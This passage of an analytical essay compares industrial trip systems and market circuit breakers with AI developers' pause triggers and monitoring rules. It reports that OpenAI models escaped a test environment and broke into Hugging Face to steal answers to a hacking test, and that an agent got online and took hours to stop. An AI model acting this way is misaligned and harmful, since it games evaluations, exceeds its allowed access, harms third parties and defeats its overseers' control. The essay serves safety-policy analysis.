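The US nuclear industry has decades of experience with automatic reactor shutdowns, which it calls *scrams*. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, the average number of automatic scrams per plant fell sharply over about 20 years. In the 2007 fiscal year, about 104 operating reactors had about 50 unplanned scrams, or about one per reactor every two years. The improvement began in the 1980s, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute,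 the industry's lobby group.

The rate seems to have fallen further since then. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial count, lists 779 scrams from 2011 to 2026. Operators started 315 by hand. The other 464 were automatic, which is roughly 30 a year, or about one per reactor every three years.

These figures include correct trips as well as false ones. If a turbine fails and the reactor scrams, the system has responded correctly to a real fault, even if nobody was in danger. The total can fall because plants have fewer real faults, their instruments give fewer false signals, or someone has relaxed the settings so that a given fault no longer causes a scram.

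Measures that the settings do not affect can help show whether scrams fell because settings were relaxed or because plants became more reliable. A looser setting does not make a pump less likely to break, for example. Between 1999 and 2008, equipment failures that forced a US reactor to stop fell from 0.16 to 0.08 per 1,000 hours of operation, and unplanned changes in power fell by about 41%. Plants were therefore running more reliably, so relaxed settings can't fully explain the fall in scrams during those years.

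The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes better safety to changes such as having at least two resident inspectors at each site, requiring plants to report serious events immediately, and paying more attention to human performance. It does not mention relaxed settings, but a regulator has little reason to publicize them. It reports that the number of significant reactor events has stayed close to zero per year for more than 25 years. If looser settings had let many serious faults through, some would probably have appeared in that count, although other reactor protections could have hidden the effect.

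Much of the decline probably came from fixing the causes of scrams, but none of these figures separate the effect of repairs from that of relaxed settings. The equipment figures also begin in 1999, so they don't cover the 1980s or most of the 1990s.

A proper answer would require going through the shutdowns one by one. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory have done part of this work by reviewing plants' reports of unplanned shutdowns from 1988 to 2022 and classifying each event. Those events would still have to be matched with every change in settings, and some changes would be hard to classify. For example, a two-second delay that keeps a brief dip in water level from causing a scram removes a cause of false trips, but it also makes the reactor respond two seconds later to a real loss of water.

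Reactor operators have a strong financial reason to avoid scrams. In the five years before NukeWorker's count, reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to full power after a scram, about the same length as OpenAI's pause in September 2026. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor produced nothing for 11 days and its electricity sold for $40 a megawatt-hour, the operator would lose about $10.6 million in sales.

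A US nuclear plant can't loosen its main trip settings without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because they are part of its licence. This may have encouraged operators to fix their equipment instead. An AI developer with a voluntary policy can either rewrite a threshold or build a better test, and rewriting the threshold is usually much quicker.

Reactor operators also had far more cases to learn from than AI developers do. With hundreds of scrams across a hundred similar plants, engineers could see when one type of valve or one maintenance procedure kept causing them. AI developers have had too few pauses to find such patterns, but they could start by studying smaller events, such as false threshold crossings in individual test runs.

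### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon belonged to Transocean and was drilling a well for BP. On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from the well and exploded, killing 11 people. Three months later, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been "inhibited". The system still monitored the rig for fire and gas but did not sound the alarm automatically.

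Williams said the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010). The alarm had been disabled for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion (WBUR, *Worker*, 2010).

Transocean denied that the alarm system was faulty. According to *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon* (Dittrick, 2011), the company said that the detectors had sent their signals to the bridge and that a person was supposed to decide whether to sound the general alarm. It defended leaving this decision to a person by arguing that an automatic general alarm would cause repeated false alarms and needless injuries, and that people would eventually stop taking the alarm seriously.

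The U.S. Coast Guard found support for both accounts. The crew had inhibited some detectors, so that a gas reading would appear on the control panel without setting off an alarm. But the general alarm was also designed to be manual, and the officer on watch was supposed to sound it once two or more detectors had activated.

Several gas alarms did reach the bridge, so the officer on watch had at least some warning. gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout* reproduces a list of contributing causes that mentions 20 alarms for the highest level of gas. The officer did not sound the general alarm until the explosions, and later told investigators that "it was a lot to take in". This is closer to the overload at Milford Haven than to a crew's loss of trust in its alarms.

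Nobody on the bridge shut down the engines either. The Coast Guard found that the officer had no training or procedure for doing so, and that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. But it accepted that stopping the engines could have let the rig drift and damage its connection to the well. Transocean gave the same reason for not making the shutdown automatic. A false trip on the rig could have caused a spill, whereas a mistaken pause in AI training mostly costs money.

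The detectors were also badly suited to automatic action. The rig had 27 combustible gas detectors but only one at each location, according to the National Academies, so voting was impossible. Thirteen of them set off automatic responses, such as stopping ventilation fans, and the others only raised an alarm. Three detectors at each engine intake would have made an automatic shutdown less prone to false trips, although the danger of the rig drifting would have remained.

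A less famous part of the testimony more closely resembles a hard trigger. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well, sat in an enclosure that kept gas out by keeping the air inside at a higher pressure. If the pressure fell, a safety system cut the panel's power. Opening the panel's doors could set off this shutdown, so the crew left it bypassed to avoid having to clear and restart the panel. The chief electrician testified to having heard that it had been "in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same.

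These trips had a known cause, so the crew might have avoided many of them by changing how they used the doors, while leaving the protection on. With the shutdown bypassed, a spark in the panel could have ignited any gas that entered it. The investigators could not determine exactly what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether the bypass made any difference.

The Coast Guard listed the bypassed alarms and shutdowns, along with poor maintenance and training, among several failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit, but it did not conclude that the inhibited alarm caused the explosion. An audit in September 2009 had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. It also found fault warnings on a panel in the drillers' cabin. These meant that the fire and gas system was not working, which the two drillers on duty did not know. False alarms explain why the crew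 silenced some detectors, but a company that tolerates broken ones probably has wider problems.

Some mariners defend inhibiting alarms. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* argues that the practice is common, and even advisable, when enough people are on watch to start the safety systems by hand, because an automatic shutdown in a storm can leave a ship without power. It adds that Deepwater Horizon had too few people on watch to start every system once the gas arrived.

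The testimony is good evidence that people will bypass alarms and trips that bother them, and that a bypass can last for years, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm this does. An AI developer could do something similar without changing its published policy, for example by exempting one urgent training run from a trigger and never removing the exemption. Anyone checking for this would have to inspect the settings in use, because the published policy would still require a pause.

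## Pressure to loosen triggers after costly pauses

The Deepwater Horizon crew bypassed a trip without changing the written rules. Companies can also loosen a trigger openly, by raising its level or deleting the rule. The fifth premise is that costly false alarms push them to do so. Testing this requires triggers with a public history, which is long for stock exchanges but short for AI developers.

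### US trading halts from 1988 to 2012

US exchanges stop all trading when share prices fall far enough in a day, under a rule called a *circuit breaker*. It is a hard trigger because the halt is automatic. The exchanges adopted it in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day and a flood of orders nearly shut the markets down. They wanted planned halts to replace the disorderly ones that happen when buyers disappear. An alarm is therefore false if prices reach the trigger level while the markets are still working well.

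The levels have since gone both up and down, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and trading firms.

| Year | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None | Crash of October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None | Rise in share prices |
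| 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% | Halts of October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% | Crash of May 2010 |

The first loosening was a response to rising share prices, not false alarms. The 1988 triggers were fixed numbers of points, so as prices rose, a 250-point fall went from 12% of the index to 4.5% by July 1996. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of US financial regulators, had expected quarterly reviews to correct for this when it proposed the rule. The exchanges left the levels unchanged for more than eight years, then raised them in January 1997 at the regulators' urging, before the rule had ever stopped trading.

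The danger implied by a fixed score on an AI test can change in a similar way. If defenders get better at blocking attacks, a hacking score of 60% means less danger than it used to, and a higher trigger would give the same protection as before. The danger can also rise, for example if attackers find tools that get more out of a model with the same score.

On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered a 30-minute trading halt at 2:36 p.m. The index was down 4.5%, and it had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Within 24 minutes of reopening, prices fell to the second trigger, which ended trading for the day. The index rose 4.7% the next day.

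Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, then interviewed the most active trading firms. All of them thought the first trigger was too low, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). None had seen panic selling by customers, and most had waited for the halt to end. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found "no prudential need" for the halts. Better measurement could not have prevented these false alarms, because the price measurements were correct but the markets were not about to break down.

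In April 1998, within six months of the false alarms, the exchanges widened the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. This mostly restored the original protection, which had become stricter by accident. The first two triggers were now close to the 12% and 19% of 1988. The exchanges also lengthened the first halt from 30 minutes to an hour if it came before 2 p.m. The changes are therefore weaker support for the fifth premise than their timing suggests.

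Loosening a trigger after a false alarm can therefore be a sensible correction, but it is harmful if the new level misses dangers that the rule was supposed to catch. That may have happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, and some shares briefly sold for a penny, but the fall was too small to trip the 10% trigger.

The first market-wide halt would not have tripped even if prices had fallen further, because the crash began at 2:32 p.m. and since 1998 that halt had not applied after 2:30. Regulators had set the cutoff to avoid another early close like the one in 1997, but their response to that false alarm made a miss more likely. Prices recovered without a market-wide halt, so the miss may have done little harm, but regulators still treated it as a reason to change the rule.

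In 2012, the exchanges lowered the triggers to 7%, 13% and 20%, applied the first two until 3:25 p.m., and cut those halts to 15 minutes. They also switched to the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies. Shorter halts made false alarms less disruptive, so lower triggers were easier to justify.

### The four halts of March 2020

The new triggers first stopped trading in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic caused share prices to fall steeply. The S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On 16 March, it did so one second after the market opened. The four halts lasted an hour in total.

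These halts may also have been unnecessary. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the trigger. The MWCB Working Group, however, concluded that the halts had calmed the market.

The SEC found the evidence for a calming effect inconclusive in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). Three of the halts came within minutes of the opening, so there was no normal trading beforehand to compare with what followed. Prices also tend to swing less as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. However, the SEC found that the halts did not appear to have harmed the market.

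An advisory subcommittee suggested in 2016 returning the first trigger to 10%. After the four halts, the exchanges and trading firms considered and rejected this, and the SEC made the existing levels permanent in March 2022. The exchanges now have to report on any halt within six months and review the rule whenever the market falls 5%.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did loosen a related limit in October 2020. It widened the overnight limit on falls in stock-index futures, which are contracts on the index's later value, from 5% to 7% to match the trigger for shares.

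The exchanges did not loosen the main triggers after four halts in ten days, all of them possibly needless. It probably helped that the halts were short and applied to every US stock exchange at once, so no exchange lost business to another. An AI developer that pauses alone for two weeks has neither advantage. The exchanges also needed the SEC's approval to change the trigger levels, much as reactor operators need their regulator's approval.

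### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The index fell 7% on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened. The German broadcaster DW reports that prices reached the second trigger just a minute after trading resumed from the first halt.

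The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that a spokesman for the regulator denied the rule was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" outweighed the positive one. Analysts complained that the triggers were too low and too close together.

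An approaching halt can speed up the fall that triggers it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of it. It works as follows:

1. Investors who still hold shares when trading stops cannot sell them, whatever news arrives.
2. As prices near the trigger, this risk grows, and some investors sell early.
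3. Prices have to fall further to attract buyers, who will face the same risk.
4. The fall brings the trigger closer, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.

Chen and colleagues found signs of this in S&P 500 futures trading between 2013 and 2020. As the market got closer to the trigger, trading increased and prices swung more sharply.

Other evidence from the United States points the other way. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. Neither finding is conclusive, because three of the halts came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush, and both groups represent exchanges that run circuit breakers.

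The effect may depend on how close the next trigger is and how long the halt will last. In October 1997, large US shares fell by about 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and by 0.10% a minute after it, when a second halt would end trading for the day. Nearly all the firms the SEC interviewed blamed the second trigger, though fear about the economy was also driving prices down. China's second trigger would also end trading for the day, and it was only two percentage points beyond the first. Under the current US rule, the gap is six points and the second halt lasts 15 minutes.

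China's experience supports part of the fifth premise, because a costly halt led the authorities to drop the rule within days. But prices really had fallen, and the rule may have made them fall faster, so false alarms were not the main complaint. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility.

An AI trigger could have a similar effect. A developer that expected to fail the next scheduled test might hurry to finish a training run or release a model first, especially if the pause would be long. No public case of this has come up, but setting test dates well in advance would make this kind of rushing easier.

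### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment. It lists the precautions that Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do. It separately lists stronger precautions that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow alone.

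Williams and Freund compared the new text with earlier versions and found these main differences:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If precautions are not ready | Implied pause in training and release | No promise to pause |
| Current ASL-3 precautions | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by governments | Promised for more capable models | Recommended to the industry |
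| If rivals take weaker precautions | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic adds stronger ones only if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Next trigger for AI that does AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |

The last row shows a clear rise in a trigger level. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 has no trigger at that level, but it adds a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

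Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was the "zone of ambiguity", in which a model seems close to a threshold but nobody can show whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but unclear results gave it a weak case. The studies that might have settled the question took so long that Anthropic had more powerful models by the time they finished.

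The second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth than Anthropic expected in 2023, and safety efforts had made little progress with the US federal government.

The third was that some later precautions might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the later levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided this would defeat their purpose. Easier definitions would also have loosened the policy, and outsiders might not have noticed.

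The new policy also relies on the argument that a developer that paused alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, though Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

### The critics' account

Critics put more weight on competition and broken promises. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding and never corrected them. In fact, the policy had always contained an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader exception in the second version, Anthropic might lower its precautions if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

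Because of this exception, the commitment was never absolute, so the change in 2026 was smaller than it looked. But the exception shows that Anthropic had competition in mind from the start, which makes it harder for the company to present the problem as something it learned later.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that a pause would have been a believable sign of danger because it is costly, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable would not provoke the same reaction if the company carried on. They argue that if the real obstacle is that nobody can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

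They still came to see the new policy more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and use the exception. The old text would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

### Whether false alarms played a part

No past false alarm explains the change. Anthropic had never paused under the policy. Its one major response to an uncertain alarm was to activate ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, which it says it did at reasonable cost. The loosening had also begun seven months before that activation, with the broader exception in the second version of the policy in October 2024.

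The zone of ambiguity is a different problem from false alarms. To call an alarm false, someone has to establish that the danger was absent, and Anthropic could not tell whether it was present or absent. In October 1997, regulators could see that buyers and sellers were still trading normally, so they could tell that the danger was absent.

Accurate tests would have helped Anthropic, but they would not have removed the pressure to drop the commitment. If a perfect test had shown that a model was over the limit, the company would still have needed precautions that it could not build alone, and its rivals could still have carried on. Clear proof might have helped persuade governments, so better tests could have weakened the second reason. If the model had been under the limit, the same difficulty would have returned with a later one.

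The prospect of false alarms may have mattered more. Under Anthropic's rule-out standard, once the required precautions were out of reach, an unclear test result could have forced a pause of unknown length, possibly over a harmless model. Anthropic does not say it feared this in particular, but the risk follows from its first and third reasons taken together. If so, the company loosened the trigger to avoid a costly pause that had not happened yet.

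Anthropic revised the AI research trigger again on 2 April 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress is running, or is about to run, at twice the rate expected without much help from AI, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

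It is hard to say whether this change loosens or tightens the trigger. There are now two ways to trip it instead of one, but the baseline for measuring progress is no longer the pace of 2018 to 2024. If progress without AI's help would now be faster than it was in those years, doubling it is a higher bar.

### The July 2026 dispute over OpenAI's framework

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for hacking, and the other was a more capable unreleased system. Several safety advocates thought the models had already reached the Critical level, which should have halted their development. Fortune reported the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026).

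Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. Over a weekend and without human help, the models had tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The company did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

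The wording allows both views. The first definition of Critical covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnson conceded that the attack might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. A single attack on one company is also weak evidence about "many" systems.

The second definition, a new kind of attack planned from only a general goal, fits better. The models attacked a real company without guidance, so the advocates had a reasonable case. It was not conclusive, because people could still disagree about how new the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was.

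On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Its managers had already stopped some of its most advanced work because of the attack, but without declaring that the trigger had been met. This affected the conditions for restarting, because if OpenAI had declared the models Critical in July, its framework would have required it to specify safeguards to the Critical standard before development could continue.

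A similar argument had begun in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. Critics said the company had skipped the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that this rating required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson pointed out that by July, OpenAI's models were working alone for days.

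### Triggers that do not fire

If the advocates were right in July, the trigger missed a real danger. AI developers' triggers may miss dangers more often than they raise false alarms. The public record up to late 2026 contains this disputed miss and no documented pause caused by a false alarm. This is very little evidence, and it is skewed because outsiders hear about a possible miss when a model attacks someone, while a company can keep a short mistaken pause private.

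A better reason to expect misses is that developers usually decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. Everyone could see that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% at 9:34:13 on 9 March 2020, and the halt followed. Deciding whether an attack was "novel" or a target "hardened" takes judgment. Anthropic itself acknowledged an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been reached, and a company with that incentive can read such words narrowly.

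The fifth premise therefore describes only one way a trigger can weaken. False alarms can lead a company to raise the trigger level, as the exchanges did in 1998. But a company that expects a pause to be expensive can also avoid declaring that the trigger has tripped, even if it has never had a false alarm. More precise wording would make this harder, but it could also cause more false alarms if the precise measure was a poor guide to danger.

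OpenAI's costly stops led to tighter controls. In August, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, and by October it was training its most advanced models without internet access. Most of its stops followed real escapes, whereas the US exchanges widened their triggers after halts that regulators judged needless. The fifth premise predicts this contrast if false alarms matter more than cost alone, but two cases from such different industries are weak support for it.

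## Ways to reduce false alarms and what each gives up

In 2012, US exchanges found it easier to lower their triggers because they also shortened the halts. A defender of hard triggers could take this as a sign that false alarms are a design problem, and that they count only against crude designs in which one noisy test stops everything until someone decides to restart. Better designs do make needless pauses rarer or less disruptive, but most of them also let dangerous models through more often or leave more decisions to people who would rather not pause.

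### A warning level below the pause level

A process plant sounds an alarm before it trips, and an AI developer can copy this by setting two levels. The lower one leads to more testing and the higher one to a pause. On the 200-item test from earlier, with a true score of 55% for a harmless model and 65% for a dangerous one, the results are:

| | One trigger at 60% | Warning at 57%, pause at 62% |
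|---|---|---|
| Harmless model: pause | 8% | 2% |
| Harmless model: warning only | None | 26% |
| Dangerous model: pause | 93% | 81% |
| Dangerous model: warning only | None | 18% |
| Dangerous model: no response | 7% | 1% |

Two levels reduce needless pauses and the number of dangerous models that go entirely unnoticed. But if staff ignore warnings, the developer has merely raised its trigger from 60% to 62%, and it stops 81% of dangerous models instead of 93%. More than a quarter of harmless models now set off some kind of alert, which makes staff more likely to start ignoring them.

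METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the best, uses warning levels in this way. The company runs cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, and sets the warning levels well below the scores of human experts and leading models. If a model reaches any of these levels, work can continue, but the company must start more thorough testing and adopt stricter rules. It also forecasts how much more computing power would take a model past the levels, so its managers know roughly when to expect this. The levels can be low because a false alarm at this stage leads to little more than a round of testing.

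### A response that grows with the evidence

In the earlier example, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks cost $67 million, and leaving a fifth of them idle cost $13 million. Suppose the full pause prevents $500 million in expected damage if the alarm is real, and the partial pause prevents half as much. If q is the chance that the alarm is real, the average gain in millions of dollars is 500q − 67 for the full pause and 250q − 13 for the partial one.

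The partial pause is worthwhile once q is above about 5%, but the full pause is better than the partial one only above about 22%. At 10%, the partial pause gains $12 million on average and the full pause loses $17 million, so a developer whose only option was a full pause would do better to ignore the alarm.

OpenAI's framework has two steps, with safeguards before release at the High level and also during development at the Critical level. The company's monitoring has more steps. Detectors check everything a model generates and pass suspicious activity to increasingly powerful automated investigators, so the checks that need the most computing power run on only a small part of it.

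Each extra step in a graded response adds a boundary to argue about, and a developer that wants to keep working can argue for the milder response each time. The July 2026 dispute was about such a boundary, between High and Critical. A graded response is also weak when the evidence is weak, and a new kind of danger may produce only weak evidence until it is well advanced.

### Separate levels for stopping and restarting

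A trigger with a single level will keep starting and ending pauses when a model's score is close to that level. A thermostat can avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, instead of using 20 degrees for both.

Suppose a developer tests a finished model every week and lets staff use it only while the latest score is below 60%. If the true score is exactly 60% and the errors are independent, the model switches between available and paused about 26 times a year. Waiting for a score below 55% before restoring access reduces this to about seven times a year, but the model is then unavailable 87% of the time instead of half. For a harmless model with a true score of 55%, the average needless pause grows from about one week to two.

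A lower restart level works for indicators that rise and fall, such as a count of monitoring alerts. It is less useful for capabilities, because a model that can break into a browser this month will still be able to next month, so the restart has to depend on precautions instead. Under METR's template, a halt lasts until the company confirms that its security matches what the model can do. If the company can't meet that condition, the pause has no end, and the company will be under strong pressure to rewrite the rule. When Anthropic dropped its own commitment, it cited precautions that it could not achieve alone.

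Restarts can also cause problems, as they did in an ordinary outage at OpenAI. A circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queueing changes based on outdated information, and when the pause ended, the changes took effect at once. Several servers dropped out, which disrupted service for about 30 minutes. A developer that restarts training after a pause would be wise to cancel old instructions and bring jobs back gradually.

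### Agreement between different tests

Requiring two out of three tests to agree reduces both false alarms and misses if the tests' errors are independent, as it does for pressure sensors. Tests that fail for different reasons are hard to find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways to check whether a model behaves as intended, and the limits of each. The company uses fixed tests for known risks, monitors behaviour during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods probably share fewer errors than three fixed tests would.

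But different tests may also detect different dangers. Suppose three tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, and only one of them can detect a certain danger, which it does 90% of the time. The other two go off only by chance. If the developer pauses when at least two tests raise the alarm, it catches this danger only about 9% of the time.

Requiring tests to agree therefore makes sense only when they test for the same danger. If one test measures hacking ability and another measures help with biological weapons, a positive result on either should be enough to trigger a response.

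### A confirmation step

A developer can also run a second test only after the first has raised an alarm. Suppose the first test has a 5% false-positive rate and detects 90% of dangerous models, and the second is independent and has the same rates. If the developer pauses only when both tests raise the alarm, the rates are:

- false alarms: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%
- detection: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

In the earlier example, with a base rate of 2%, the second test cuts false alarms from 49 to about two per 1,000 models. It also cuts real alarms from 18 to about 16, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 27% to 87%.

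Requiring confirmation isn't always worthwhile. It avoids about 47 needless pauses but misses about 1.8 warranted ones, so it is worthwhile only if a warranted pause prevents less than about 26 times the loss a needless one causes. At the ratio of 100 used earlier, the developer should pause on the first alarm. At a base rate of 20%, confirmation avoids 38 needless pauses but misses 18 warranted ones, and the limit falls from about 26 to about 2.

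A more sensitive second test would help a lot. If it detected 99% of dangerous models and kept the 5% false-positive rate, the developer would lose only 0.18 warranted pauses per 1,000 models at the 2% base rate. Requiring confirmation would then be worthwhile unless a warranted pause prevented more than about 260 times the harm that a needless one causes. A sensitive second test is usually slower and more expensive, but the developer would run it only on the 67 models flagged by the first test instead of all 1,000.

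If the two tests share errors, the second one filters out fewer false alarms:

| Share of errors in common | False alarms | Detection | Alarms that are real, at a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 81% | 87% |
| A fifth | 1.2% | 83% | 59% |
| Half | 2.6% | 85% | 40% |
| All | 5% | 90% | 27% |

Detection improves as the two tests become more alike, because they tend to miss the same models, so the second test rejects fewer real alarms. If the tests share all their errors, the second changes nothing, which could happen if the developer used the same lenient grader twice. The developer would then believe it had confirmed the alarm, which may be worse than having no second test.

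### Pausing before or after the check

While the second test runs, the developer has to decide whether to pause work. A pause costs $4.8 million a day if all 100,000 chips stand idle. If the model is dangerous, with a 5% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, each day of running it adds about $14 million in expected damage. Given a 27% chance that the alarm is real, the expected damage averages $3.7 million a day, so continuing to work until the test is done is slightly cheaper than pausing.

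Pausing first becomes clearly better if the developer can remove the danger by stopping only a fifth of the chips, because the pause then costs about $1 million a day. But a model that is still isolated from the internet probably carries much less than a 5% yearly risk, which favours finishing the check first.

Some harm happens before there is time for a check. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who build on its models, warns that an agent may complete an action before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. Even a short delay matters if the next action could be just as harmful.

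Whether the pause comes before or after the check also affects how hard people work on the check. A slow investigation does the developer no harm while work continues, but once work has stopped, everyone wants a fast answer. This pressure shortens needless pauses, but it may also lead tired or hurried staff to clear a real alarm.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule of August 2026 gives the safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to check a top-priority alert that suggests a model has violated a critical security boundary. Unless they show conclusively in that time that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

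SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says staff are "required" to pause, and Fortune also presents the pause as a fixed part of the procedure. OpenAI's own word is "expected", which is slightly weaker and might allow someone to decide against pausing. Under either wording, the rule is close to a hard trigger with a brief confirmation step.

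OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so the activity should stop if the evidence is unclear or the teams disagree. Suppose there are 100 false top-priority alerts and two real ones, and staff can correctly settle 80% of each kind within the half-hour deadline. OpenAI's rule would cause 20 needless pauses and let no real violation continue past the deadline. If staff instead had to prove that an alert was real before pausing, there would be no needless pauses, but an average of 0.4 real violations would continue. OpenAI's rule is therefore better if letting a real violation continue is more than 50 times as harmful as needlessly pausing one activity.

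The time limit also ensures that, if an alert is real, the activity continues for at most half an hour after staff receive it. If the alert is false and staff can prove it within that half hour, the company loses only some of their time. If they can't, the company must pause that one activity, but not all of its training. The rule doesn't limit how long the pause lasts, so the loss depends on how quickly staff can finish investigating.

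A deadline for the decision covers only part of the delay. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity, so a real violation could continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rule. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes a much longer delay in September, a month after OpenAI announced the rule.

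In November, OpenAI presented a system for stopping jobs faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system tracks every job in which the company's researchers run a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The system also halts output if it breaks down, so a fault could cause a spurious pause. OpenAI has accepted that risk because the alternative is models that keep running when nobody can stop them.

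OpenAI automatically stops a training job, with no waiting period, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A hard trigger makes sense here because OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, so a real connection has few innocent explanations and half an hour of discussion would add little.

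### Pausing only the affected activity

Suppose a developer has ten similar projects and an alarm goes off in one of them. There is a 70% chance that any danger is confined to that project, and a 30% chance that it comes from something all ten share and is spread evenly among them. Pausing only that project removes 73% of the expected danger and stops a tenth of the work. Pausing the other nine too would remove the remaining 27%, but it would stop the other nine-tenths of the work.

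In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also applied the strictest requirements to all other work related to hacking, because a weakness in a test environment could matter for other models too.

A company can also limit a pause to one stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release, so an alarm about customers misusing a model need not stop research on it. But a fault in the model itself will be present at every stage.

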